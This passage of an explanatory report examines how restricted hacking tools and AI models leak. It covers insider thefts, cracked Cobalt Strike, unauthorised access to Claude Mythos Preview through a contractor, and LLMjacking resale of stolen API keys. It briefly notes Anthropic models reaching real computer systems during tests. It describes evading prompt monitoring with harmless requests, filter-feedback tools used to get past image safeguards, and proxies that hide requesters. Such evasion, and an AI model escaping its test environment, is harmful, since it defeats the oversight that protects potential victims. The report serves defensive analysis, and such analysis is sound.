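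Researchers at the security company Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna with Operation Triangulation, an iPhone espionage campaign whose exploits they had discovered in 2023. One of Coruna's exploits against the kernel, the core of the operating system, was an updated version of one from that campaign. The researchers are confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. They also concluded that Coruna's makers designed it as a whole rather than assembling it from other people's code. This suggests that one professional developer, possibly Trenchant, worked on the exploits over several years.

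The evidence that Coruna escaped through Williams is weaker. He was selling iPhone-era exploits to a Russian broker at the right time, and a suspected Russian group later had the kit. Security expert Bruce Schneier thinks Coruna seems to have escaped this way, but he calls TechCrunch's account of the route speculation. Neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury has said that any of the eight components were part of Coruna. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread. The first user it saw was a customer of a surveillance company. Google names neither, so the customer could have been a legitimate buyer or someone who had already received a leaked copy. Another group could have captured the exploits during an attack, much as APT31 may have done with the NSA's.

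Trenchant probably made at least part of Coruna, and Williams is a plausible but unproven source of the leak. If he was the source, tools he sold to one broker ended up with criminals who attacked ordinary phone users. If he was not, there was a second leak of a very valuable kit, and it remains unexplained.

### What insider controls would have changed

Most security measures are meant to keep outsiders out, but insiders already have access and usually a good reason to handle the material. Controls on insiders therefore aim to stop anyone from taking a tool without someone else agreeing or noticing. The CIA's task force recommended special protection for zero-days and hacking tools, with staff, knowledge and tools separated so that people can reach only what they need.

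Two-person access requires a second authorised person to approve before anyone can open or copy the most sensitive material. Schulte acted alone in an empty office. If the backups had required two people, he would have had to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. A similar rule for changes to administrator rights would have stopped him from taking back his old project earlier that month. But such rules would have given little protection while staff shared administrator passwords, because someone with two accounts can approve their own request.

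With Williams, the second person would have needed a separate password and a job outside his chain of command, perhaps on L3Harris's own security staff. Williams was the general manager and could fire people, so an employee he asked for a signature might not have felt able to refuse. Even with an independent approver, he could have invented a business reason for seeing a component, since his unit sold such components.

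A network can limit copying by restricting removable drives, blocking outbound transfers or raising an alarm when someone moves an unusual amount of data. These limits would have made Schulte's theft much harder, because he took so much at once. Deleting old data or moving it off the network would also have left him less to take. The Gold folder is some evidence that stronger protection and large size help prevent theft, though the CIA could not be sure that the folder wasn't stolen.

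An alarm for large transfers would probably have missed Williams, who took eight components over more than three years. A stricter rule about who can have the code would have protected it better, because a general manager needs to know what his company sells and to whom, but rarely needs a working copy of an exploit.

Logs help only if the people whose actions they record cannot alter them and someone independent reads them. Schulte deleted hundreds of log files. If the network had also sent its logs to a system that the developers could not reach, the copies would have survived, and the deletion would have been a warning. The CIA could then have begun replacing its tools and telling companies about flaws most of a year earlier, though the files might still have reached WikiLeaks, since Schulte sent them within about two weeks.

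Independent review might have made the most difference in Williams's case. He returned to the company's network repeatedly over several years, so a reviewer would have had many chances to ask why a general manager was handling exploit code. Access logs could also have shown whether the developer he fired had ever opened the leaked files. The reviewer would have needed to report to someone above Williams.

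Even without these controls, the CIA had a warning, because it had caught Schulte abusing his administrator rights shortly before the theft. His managers removed those rights without checking for open sessions, and left him in the building with a grievance. More generally, the task force found that security staff, human resources, medical staff, counterintelligence and line managers sometimes failed to combine what they knew about an employee. It partly blamed a culture that valued creativity and collaboration above security. The centre had been under pressure to produce tools, and approvals and restrictions slow down the people who build them.

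An AI company employee with access to a model's weights is in much the same position as Schulte. Someone at an approved customer has less to steal, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer also keeps its own records of requests, which a manager like Williams could not delete or so easily blame on a subordinate. But some customers are exempt from data retention, and Anthropic's default period of 30 days is short compared with a theft that lasted three years. An insider could also ask the model for exploits that his employer needs, then sell copies of them. The developer would see an ordinary request from an approved user and have no record of the sale.

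## Cobalt Strike and other attack tools licensed to vetted buyers

Trenchant sold its exploits only to the US government and selected allies. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool from 2012, has a much wider market because companies use it to test their own defences. Its owner, the software company Fortra, screens every buyer before supplying a copy, much as Anthropic and OpenAI now screen applicants for their restricted models.

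### What the tool does and who may buy it

Cobalt Strike imitates what an intruder does after getting into a network. A tester first gets a small program called Beacon onto a machine in the network, for example by persuading an employee to open an attachment. Beacon connects to a server the tester controls, which lets the tester run commands, copy files and move on to other machines. The test shows the organisation whether its security staff would notice a real intruder. Fortra says the product "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates". Customers pay for that realism, which makes the tool just as useful to a real intruder.

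Fortra describes these controls on sales:

- It checks every order and trial request for signs of deception.
- It assesses whether the buyer has a plausible use for the tool, and takes the buyer's location into account.
- It compares foreign buyers with US government lists of prohibited parties, and reports every export sale and trial to the government.
- It lets only approved applicants and customers download the software.
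- It makes customers agree to ethical use, and some must also sign a more specific statement of what they may do.

The trial version of Cobalt Strike is worse at evading security software than the full version. The full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates, which can help trace an attack to a particular licence. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* gives an older price of $3,500 for a year. At that price, cost alone would not have kept many criminals out.

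Strategic Cyber LLC, which made Cobalt Strike before Fortra bought it in 2020, describes a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The name and location raised no concerns, but the company could not see why a small police force would need the tool, so it refused. A few days later it got an oddly written reply from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that someone had hacked the department's printer and called to warn the department. The applicant would have passed an identity check because the police department was real, but the company turned the request down because it also considered need.

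### How criminals and states got copies

Screening controls only the first transfer, from vendor to buyer. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that criminals steal older versions and "crack" them, altering the software to run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded such copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. They also benefit from the free training guides and videos that come with the legal product, so they need little skill or money.

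It is not clear from these accounts who leaked the first copies. Trial versions are one likely source. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, refuses to let prospective customers host trials themselves and cites Cobalt Strike as an example of a product that leaked that way. Cobalt Strike's source code has also leaked, and anyone who has it can build a version without a licence check.

Brute Ratel C4, a commercial attack tool from another vendor, also leaked and circulated on criminal forums, according to Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks the servers hackers use.

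Attackers have done a lot of harm with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In 2021 they used one against Ireland's Health Service Executive. Microsoft reports that they took over more than 80 per cent of its IT system and forced the organisation, which has over 100,000 people, offline. Criminals also used cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica, and over two years hackers tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with them.

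Microsoft links the ransomware families that criminals deploy with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Cobalt Strike may not have played a part in every attack, because the figure counts attacks by those ransomware families. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies. These governments could presumably have paid for tools of their own, but a cracked copy is free and looks the same as the copies other attackers use.

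The vendor acknowledged that its screening was imperfect, saying of the tool that "inevitably it will occasionally be misappropriated" (Cobalt Strike, 2021). Misuse was already more than occasional. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found the tool's Beacon implant in 28 per cent of the break-ins it investigated that year.

### The court order and Operation Morpheus

Fortra could not switch the copies off, so it went after the servers that controlled them. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. The three could notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline. Without its server, a Beacon on a victim's machine gets no further instructions. The claimants also used copyright law, since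 the criminals had altered and abused Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

The order was temporary at first. In TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023), Amy Hogan-Burney of Microsoft said the company would seek a permanent injunction because it expected the criminals to move to new hosts. A Microsoft researcher thought the main benefit was the legal authority to take down servers continually rather than just once.

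Police followed in the last week of June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led after more than two and a half years of preparation. Police and private companies acted against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of those instances (86 per cent) were down.

This is a count of internet addresses, so it is weak evidence of how many copies remain. Taking a server offline leaves the software on the criminal's own disk, ready to install on another rented machine. Morpheus recovered no copies, but it was worth doing because it interrupted attacks that were under way and made new ones harder to run.

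### Fortra's claim of an 80 per cent fall

In March 2025 Fortra announced that unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, as reported in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The figure refers to the number of copies observed each day, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Fortra also said that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains.

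Neither report includes the numbers behind the percentage or Fortra's counting method. The observers can count only the copies they can see, so the count would also fall if criminals hid their servers better. Fortra has a commercial interest in the claim because it still sells Cobalt Strike, and a tool notorious for its use in attacks on hospitals is harder to sell and to defend to regulators. Fortra repeated the percentage in a segment it sponsored on SC Media.

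Fortra also says the average takedown time fell to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Cybersecurity Dive defines this as the time from first detecting a server that runs an unauthorised copy to getting it offline. Takedowns may still be too slow for many victims. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 where the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note, the median time from break-in to announcement was seven days.

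The best independent check comes from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which gives the share of its investigations that involved Beacon:

| Year | Share of investigations with Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

These figures support Fortra's claim that abuse has fallen a long way, but they give much less support to its explanation, because half of the fall since 2021 had happened by the end of 2022, before the court order. Better detection may account for some of the fall, since Google published rules for spotting illicit versions in 2022. Attackers also have other options. Mandiant describes intruders who rely on the administration tools already in a victim's network, which leaves less for security software to find.

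### Where things stood in 2026

Recorded Future found a much smaller change. More than half of the control servers it linked to attack tools in 2025 ran Cobalt Strike, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that drop came from Recorded Future adding more tools to its count, and the number of Cobalt Strike detections fell only slightly.

Mandiant counts break-ins serious enough for a victim to call in investigators, while Recorded Future counts servers on the internet. Recorded Future thinks most of these tools have both lawful and criminal users, so its total includes servers run by penetration testers who paid for their licences. If criminals stopped using the tool but testers kept it, Mandiant's figure would fall sharply and Recorded Future's would barely change. That could explain most of the gap between their figures, though nobody has published a count that separates licensed servers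 from the rest.

Criminals and spies still use Cobalt Strike. A later report from Recorded Future (2026), on the first half of the year, lists Beacon among the tools that attackers most often used after exploiting a flaw. Much of this comes from one campaign, StrikeShark, whose operators used Beacon after exploiting any of thirteen flaws. The company also collected 52,567 distinct Cobalt Strike files in those six months, more than for any other malware family but one. These files contained only 1,250 different server configurations, which suggests that attackers were repeatedly repackaging a fairly small number of setups.

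Attackers who give up Cobalt Strike can easily replace it. Most of the twenty attack tools that Recorded Future saw most often in 2025 are wholly or partly open-source, so attackers can get them without passing a vendor's vetting or cracking a licence. Bob Erdman of Fortra told ITPro that he expected some abusers to switch to other tools and others to move their servers to countries where Fortra and the police have less reach. A fall in the abuse of one product therefore does not mean an equal fall in attacks.

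### Hacking Team

Vetting customers does not prevent a break-in at the vendor. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. The files included emails, customer records, the spyware's source code and working exploits. One of the exploits used a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed in its Flash Player, which was then installed on a great many computers.

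Criminals were using that exploit within about two days. They added it to exploit kits, ready-made packages that attack people who visit a malicious or hacked web page. Adobe released a fix on 8 July, three days after the leak, and fixed two more Flash flaws revealed in the same files the following week.

Microsoft had patched the Windows flaws exploited by the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Hacking Team, however, had kept the flaws in Adobe Flash secret because its product depended on them, so Adobe learned of them from the same leak as criminals did. The exploits lost much of their value once people had updated Flash, but Hacking Team could not take back its leaked source code.

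### Installed software and hosted models

Customers install Cobalt Strike on machines they control. Any licence check also runs on those machines, so someone with enough skill can change the program to skip the check. Fortra has improved its protection against the methods used to crack older versions, but this helps only with new copies, and the old ones still work. A single copy that is stolen, or leaked by a careless or dishonest customer, can supply everyone else indefinitely.

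AI companies start with far more control over a hosted model than Fortra had over Cobalt Strike. The model's checks run on the developer's servers, where customers cannot remove them. The developer can cut off an account without asking a court or writing to 129 internet providers, and it can tighten a misuse classifier for every user at once. It also receives every request, whereas Fortra has to search the open internet for copies of its software and work out which are unlicensed.

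That advantage is smaller if an approved customer resells or shares access. A dishonest customer could set up a relay that forwards other people's requests to the model as its own. The developer would have checked the customer's identity but would not know who was writing the requests. Hardware security keys and lists of permitted network addresses keep out thieves, but they would do little here because the customer is cooperating, and the requests would arrive from a permitted address under a valid login.

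The developer might still notice an odd mix of targets, or more work than one team could plausibly do. But honest customers can show the same patterns. A security firm with hundreds of clients will send requests about hundreds of unrelated networks, and OpenAI lets approved partners build its cyber models into services for others. This makes a ban on resale hard to enforce.

Even so, shared access is a less serious leak than a cracked copy. The buyers all depend on one account, so they lose the model when the developer closes it, though they keep any exploits they have already made. To continue, the reseller has to get another account through vetting or find another willing account holder, while the sellers of cracked Cobalt Strike had to obtain the software only once. The size of the trade in hosted access would therefore depend on how quickly developers notice the resale and how hard it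 is to get approved again.

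## Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

A few outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview even though it is a hosted model and they could not crack a copy of it as criminals did with Cobalt Strike. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it and its limited release, Project Glasswing, and had used it regularly since.

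### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

Nearly everything known about the case comes from one person, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously for fear of reprisal. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), citing TechCrunch, describes this person as a worker at an Anthropic contractor and says the group relied on that worker's access. The main witness therefore seems to be the insider who made the access possible. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that the person supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group could use the model. The evidence for how the group got in, and for the claim that it did nothing harmful, is mostly the person's word.

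The group belongs to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces the main paragraphs of Bloomberg's report, describes bots that search unsecured websites for details that Anthropic and other companies have posted. In March, Anthropic had accidentally revealed that Mythos existed, so groups like this could start looking before the launch. The person said the group wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc with them.

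Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" to the model through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*. A vendor environment is the set of systems an outside firm uses to do work for the company. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to develop its models. The company had not detected any breach outside the vendor environment or any compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic did not confirm that the access had happened or explain how.

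The reported route therefore ran through a firm that helps Anthropic test its models. Nobody has reported that a Glasswing participant was involved. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen" as Anthropic added more of them. Any restricted release carries that risk, but it does not explain this case, because the contractor could presumably still have reached the model if Anthropic had given it to only one customer.

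### From LiteLLM to Mythos

The incident began with an attack on LiteLLM, a free, open-source package that programmers use to connect their software to many AI models. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen credential to publish altered versions of it, which collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The altered versions were online only briefly, but companies often install new versions of such packages automatically, without anyone deciding to trust them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

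One of the companies affected was Mercor, a San Francisco startup that recruits experts to help train AI models. Futurism reports that Mercor disclosed the break-in in late March, and cites New York Magazine for the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired the firm. According to Tom's Hardware, a different group, Lapsus$, targeted Mercor and used the LiteLLM compromise to get in. The group allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data.

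The stolen data included job candidates' profiles and personal information, and several class actions against Mercor followed. Meta paused its contracts with the firm. The known victims are the people whose details Mercor held, since nobody has identified anyone attacked with Mythos.

Mercor also handled data from AI companies. Bloomberg's source said the breach had revealed details of the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models. The group used these details, along with search tools common among security researchers, to make an educated guess about where Mythos was. Anthropic has not confirmed this part of the story, as its statements to reporters did not mention Mercor or LiteLLM. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, points out that the Mercor breach was public before the Mythos release and argues that Anthropic should have prepared for someone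 to use the stolen information.

Guessing where a model is should not be enough to use it without permission. Here the contractor's position mattered more than the guess, because they had permission to use Anthropic's models and its evaluation software through a company for which they had done contract work. Bloomberg did not name the company, citing security reasons, and Anthropic has not named it either.

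Reports differ on some details of the contractor's role. The Next Web describes someone currently employed at the contractor, while the paragraphs on Slashdot say only that the person had "performed contract work", which could mean the job was over. It is also unclear how the other members got in. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials. Bloomberg refers more vaguely to "access the person had".

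The biggest unknown is whether the contractor was authorised to use Mythos. If so, the contractor was an insider who shared that access with friends. If not, Anthropic or its vendor had given the contractor general permission to use unreleased models, and nothing checked whether that permission should cover Mythos. In *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026), Shane Fry of RunSafe Security describes the access in a way that fits the second explanation better, but he was also relying on press reports. The person's claim that the group could use "a slew" of other unreleased Anthropic models also supports the second explanation, because a contractor might well have permission to test one new model but is less likely to need all of them.

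### Safeguards that could have stopped it

Several organisations had a chance to break the chain, and most of the measures they needed are ordinary ones.

| Step | Safeguard | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers publish altered versions of LiteLLM | Better protection for the credentials that allow someone to publish the package | The package's maintainers |
| Hackers use the compromise to enter Mercor | A delay and a check before installing new versions; fewer passwords and keys stored where a package can read them | Mercor |
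| Stolen data reveals how Anthropic names its models | Giving suppliers fewer technical details; changing the format after a breach | Mercor and Anthropic |
| A contractor has access to unreleased models | Permission only for the models in the current assignment, ending when the assignment does | Anthropic and its vendor |
| The group finds Mythos and the model responds | A check that this account has approval for this particular model | Anthropic, or the vendor if it controlled access |

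Tom's Hardware presents the case as a chain of breaches, each causing the next, from LiteLLM to Mercor to Anthropic. That probably overstates how necessary the early breaches were. Someone who evaluates Anthropic's models for a living has a good chance of learning how the company names them, and the group's bots were already collecting such details from public websites. The group might have made the same guess without the Mercor breach.

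Hiding the location better would not have helped for long either, because too many people needed to know it for their work. Underhill recommends addresses that outsiders cannot predict, which would have stopped this guess. But about 50 organisations had legitimate access to Mythos, and some of their staff would have had to know how to reach it.

Checking whether each account is approved for each model does not depend on secrecy. If the contractor had no approval for Mythos, the server would have rejected the request even though the guess was right. Anthropic needed to keep a list of who could use its most restricted model and enforce it everywhere the model ran, including in its vendors' systems. This would have been the easiest way to stop the unauthorised access, and Anthropic could have done it without relying on Mercor or the maintainers of LiteLLM.

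The check would have failed if the contractor was approved to use Mythos. The vendor would then have had to provide the protection, for example by allowing access only from computers it managed. Summer Fowler, quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends keeping vendors in separate parts of the network and giving them credentials that soon expire. These measures would limit what an outsider could reach with a borrowed login and how long the login would work. Neither would stop a contractor from typing in a friend's requests at an approved computer, but that is slow, and only one person can do it at a time.

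### Monitoring prompts and monitoring users

The group told Bloomberg that it had not given Mythos any prompts related to cybersecurity. It had asked for things like simple websites, partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so any monitoring by Anthropic for harmful requests had not exposed the group in two weeks.

A misuse classifier can catch a legitimate customer who asks for ransomware, but a request for a simple website contains nothing harmful to detect, whoever sends it. The group's requests were harmless, but its members were not allowed to use the model at all.

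Monitoring users means checking which account is using the model, whether that account is approved, and whether the person using it seems to be the one it was issued to. In April this should have been easier for Mythos than for most products, because so few organisations had permission to use it. Anthropic could have compared the accounts using the model with the list of approved ones, which would have revealed any unlisted account on the first day without anyone reading a prompt. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic can log and track how people use its models, so the company appears to have had the data.

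If the contractor was on the list, the comparison would have found nothing, and Anthropic would have needed subtler signs. One is a login in use from several places at once. Another is a contractor who spends two weeks on work outside the assignment, although a real evaluator might also ask a new model to build a website. Telling misuse from real evaluation requires knowing what the contractor is supposed to be testing. Fowler suggests logs that record "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". The vendor is more likely to know the reason for the access, and the developer is more likely to see the requests, so they would have to share that information.

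Mythos also shows why prompts are a particularly poor guide to unauthorised use of a model for security work. Glasswing participants had permission to look for serious flaws in important software, and an attacker would ask for much the same thing. A request for a working exploit is suspicious in itself when sent to a public chatbot, but it may be part of the customer's job when sent to a restricted hacking model, where the main difference between a permitted request and a forbidden one is who sends it.

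Prompt monitoring may still have helped. If the person's account is true, fear of detection kept the group from using the model's most dangerous abilities. But the group had an unusual reason to be careful, because it wanted to keep playing with the model for as long as possible. A criminal who needed only one exploit could have asked for it, kept the answer and accepted losing the account.

Monitoring users is also easier to combine with privacy. Many companies do not want an AI developer to store their prompts, but a record of which account used which model, and when, reveals much less. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If that monitoring covers only requests to the model, it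 would miss another group that asks for websites.

### How serious the access was

No one has reported any harm from the group's use of Mythos. The users did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, whereas the NSA and Fortra could not switch off copies of their tools once others had them. Pia Hüsch, of the British think tank RUSI, told Hart that no company is completely secure and that people are often the weakest link. She thought it seemed "a bit lucky" that nothing worse had happened.

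The case looks worse when judged by how little the group needed: a contractor's permissions, some leaked information and a guess. It got in on the first day, so defenders had no head start on it. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the security industry has dealt with for 20 years. Jeff Brown, one of the experts quoted by IANS, found the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness".

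As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic also did not discover the access on its own. It started investigating after Bloomberg asked about the access or published its story, much as the CIA learned of Schulte's theft from WikiLeaks. The public knows about the group only because the contractor talked to a journalist. Someone who wanted to use Mythos for attacks would have had good reason to keep quiet.

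This makes it hard to rely on Anthropic's statement, made within about a day of the report, that it had found no sign of a problem beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic had apparently missed this group for two weeks, so its failure to detect others is weak evidence that there were none, though it may well have been right, since by then it knew where to look. It also did not rule out that somebody else had used the same vendor's environment, or address the claim about other unreleased models.

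Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not got in too. Neither offers evidence beyond how easy the access was. The Discord group had a member with real permissions. A foreign agency would have had to obtain these by recruiting a contractor or stealing a login. Intelligence agencies are good at both, so the suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that one gained access.

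Daring Fireball also argued that the access was a colossal failure if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, and that Anthropic has exaggerated the danger if the access was no big deal. Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker whom the Shadow Brokers named in 2017, leaned towards the second view. He told IANS that the lack of detection strengthened his belief that Anthropic was holding Mythos back more because it lacked computing capacity than for security reasons.

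That inference is weak, because organisations often protect valuable things badly. The CIA thought its hacking tools were valuable, yet its programmers shared administrator passwords. There is also outside evidence that Mythos is capable. Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Jungco reports that in several test attempts the model completed a simulated 32-step attack that would take human professionals days. The better explanation for the lack of harm is that this group did not want to attack anyone. Hüsch said the case shows "how wide the circle of people" is who could gain the same access, and some of those people will want to carry out attacks.

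### What Anthropic has disclosed since

According to Jungco, the investigation was still going on on 22 April and its scope was unclear. There is no known public account of how it ended. The group could use the model for at least two weeks, but the date it lost access is unknown. The number of users, the vendor's name and what happened to the contractor are also unknown.

Anthropic announced security changes later in the year, but in response to other incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, links the changes to incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration in another third party's evaluation environment caused some of those incidents, so vendors' systems were clearly still a weak point, though they failed in a different way.

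The login and device rules that Anthropic introduced in October would make a repeat harder if they also applied to vendors. But Anthropic wrote them for customers who apply to use its models, and did not specify in them whether firms that test a model before its release must follow them too. If those firms are exempt, a contractor could get access to the next restricted model earlier than any customer and with fewer checks.

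## Stolen keys and the resale of model access

The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview relied on a contractor who had permission to use Anthropic's models. People without such a contact can buy stolen access instead. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for using someone else's paid or private model access without permission, usually with a stolen API key or through an exposed server. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says it coined the term in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* LLMjacking has since become an organised trade. It threatens containment most if the stolen access includes restricted models, because a key gives whoever has it its owner's permissions.

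### How a leaked key becomes a service

Thieves can't guess an API key, so they look for places where its owner has exposed it. Some programmers type a key into a program and forget to remove it before publishing the code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Keys also turn up in messages that colleagues send each other while fixing an urgent problem. SecurityBrief, summarising a Google report, adds that some password-stealing malware now targets the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may hold keys in plain text.

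GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 keys and other secrets for AI services exposed in public GitHub code during 2025, 81 per cent more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks. The count includes secrets for databases and other supporting tools, so many of them would not let a thief run a leading model. About 113,000 were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

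Many exposed secrets no longer work, but those that do can last for years. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public settings files that connect models to other tools, but only 2,117 were valid. In January 2026 it retested credentials that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked. That test included credentials of every kind. AI keys may not last as long, because a thief who uses one heavily runs up a bill that the owner will eventually see.

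A thief first checks that a key works. One group did this with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which covers research by Google and Mandiant. The thief can then sell the key to a reseller, who adds it to a reverse proxy, a server that forwards customers' prompts to the AI company using stolen keys and returns the answers. The AI company sees a request from the victim's account and cannot tell who wrote it.

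Resellers usually combine many keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes proxies that use dozens or hundreds of credentials, including one with 55 DeepSeek keys. Spreading requests across many accounts keeps the extra use on each one small enough for its owner to overlook. Some customers want sexual images or school essays, and others want to get around bans on ChatGPT in countries such as Russia, Iran and China.

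The victim pays for the thieves' use of the models. Mandiant investigated cases in 2026 in which the charges passed $100,000 in a day, and some organisations owed up to $1 million before they cut the thieves off. One thief, who supplied stolen keys to a reseller called Jet Night, made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes a service at that price can make a profit only with stolen keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97 per cent elsewhere.

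The trade seems to have grown quickly this year. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence team told journalists that it had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and that a real ecosystem was now emerging (Infor.pl, *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, 2026). Some groups now specialise in breaking into companies, and others in selling the access. Average prices for stolen AI accounts have more than doubled, though buyers pay little for personal accounts and more for business ones. Most of this is Google's account, and Google sells cloud services and security advice.

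An AI company has trouble blocking the people behind the abuse because they are not its customers. Cancelling a stolen key ends the theft from that victim, but it also stops the victim's own software until they install a new key. It interrupts the reseller's service only briefly, because the reseller moves its users to another key. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had revoked keys. Some sellers promise free replacement credentials if the AI company blocks an account.

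### Storm-2139

The best documented reseller case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft revoked their access and on 19 December sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, named four of the alleged developers and suppliers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam.

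Microsoft has given two slightly different accounts of how the group got the keys. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly. Its complaint alleges systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but says Microsoft does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. Some may have come from break-ins, since Microsoft found that at least one defendant had been active on a site for trading breached data.

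The network had creators, providers and users. The creators wrote an image-making program and a reverse proxy. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. People who couldn't write code could use the program, which showed them when Microsoft's filters had rejected a prompt. Microsoft says this feedback helped the group learn how to get around the filters.

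The known abuse was mainly illegal sexual imagery rather than hacking. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used DALL·E, an image generator that is no use for writing exploits, to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. As far as Microsoft could tell, three of the seven users it sued had made nothing prohibited. But Microsoft could see only what happened on its own service, and two of the named defendants allegedly ran proxies that also gave customers access to several other companies' models. Those customers' use of the other models is unknown.

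The size of the network is also uncertain. After the lawsuit became public in January 2025, someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers about a proxy that they said had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft suspects that several of the people who wrote to its lawyers were members trying to blame each other, so the number may be exaggerated.

The court issued a temporary restraining order, then a preliminary injunction, and let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft said this disrupted the service, and that it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It dropped its claims against a suspected creator in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case. There is no known public report of a final judgment, so the claims against the named defendants remain allegations.

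The seizure removed one group's infrastructure but had little effect on the wider trade. Many of these proxies are based on a program that had been public since April 2023, more than a year before Microsoft noticed the abuse, and people have since made many modified copies of it.

### Attack agents that run on other people's models

By 2026 some LLMjackers wanted the models for hacking. Symantec, a security company, set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an AI service open to anyone and recorded what attackers did to it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reported in October that the decoy had received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most of the requests came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen API keys or checking for exposed settings files.

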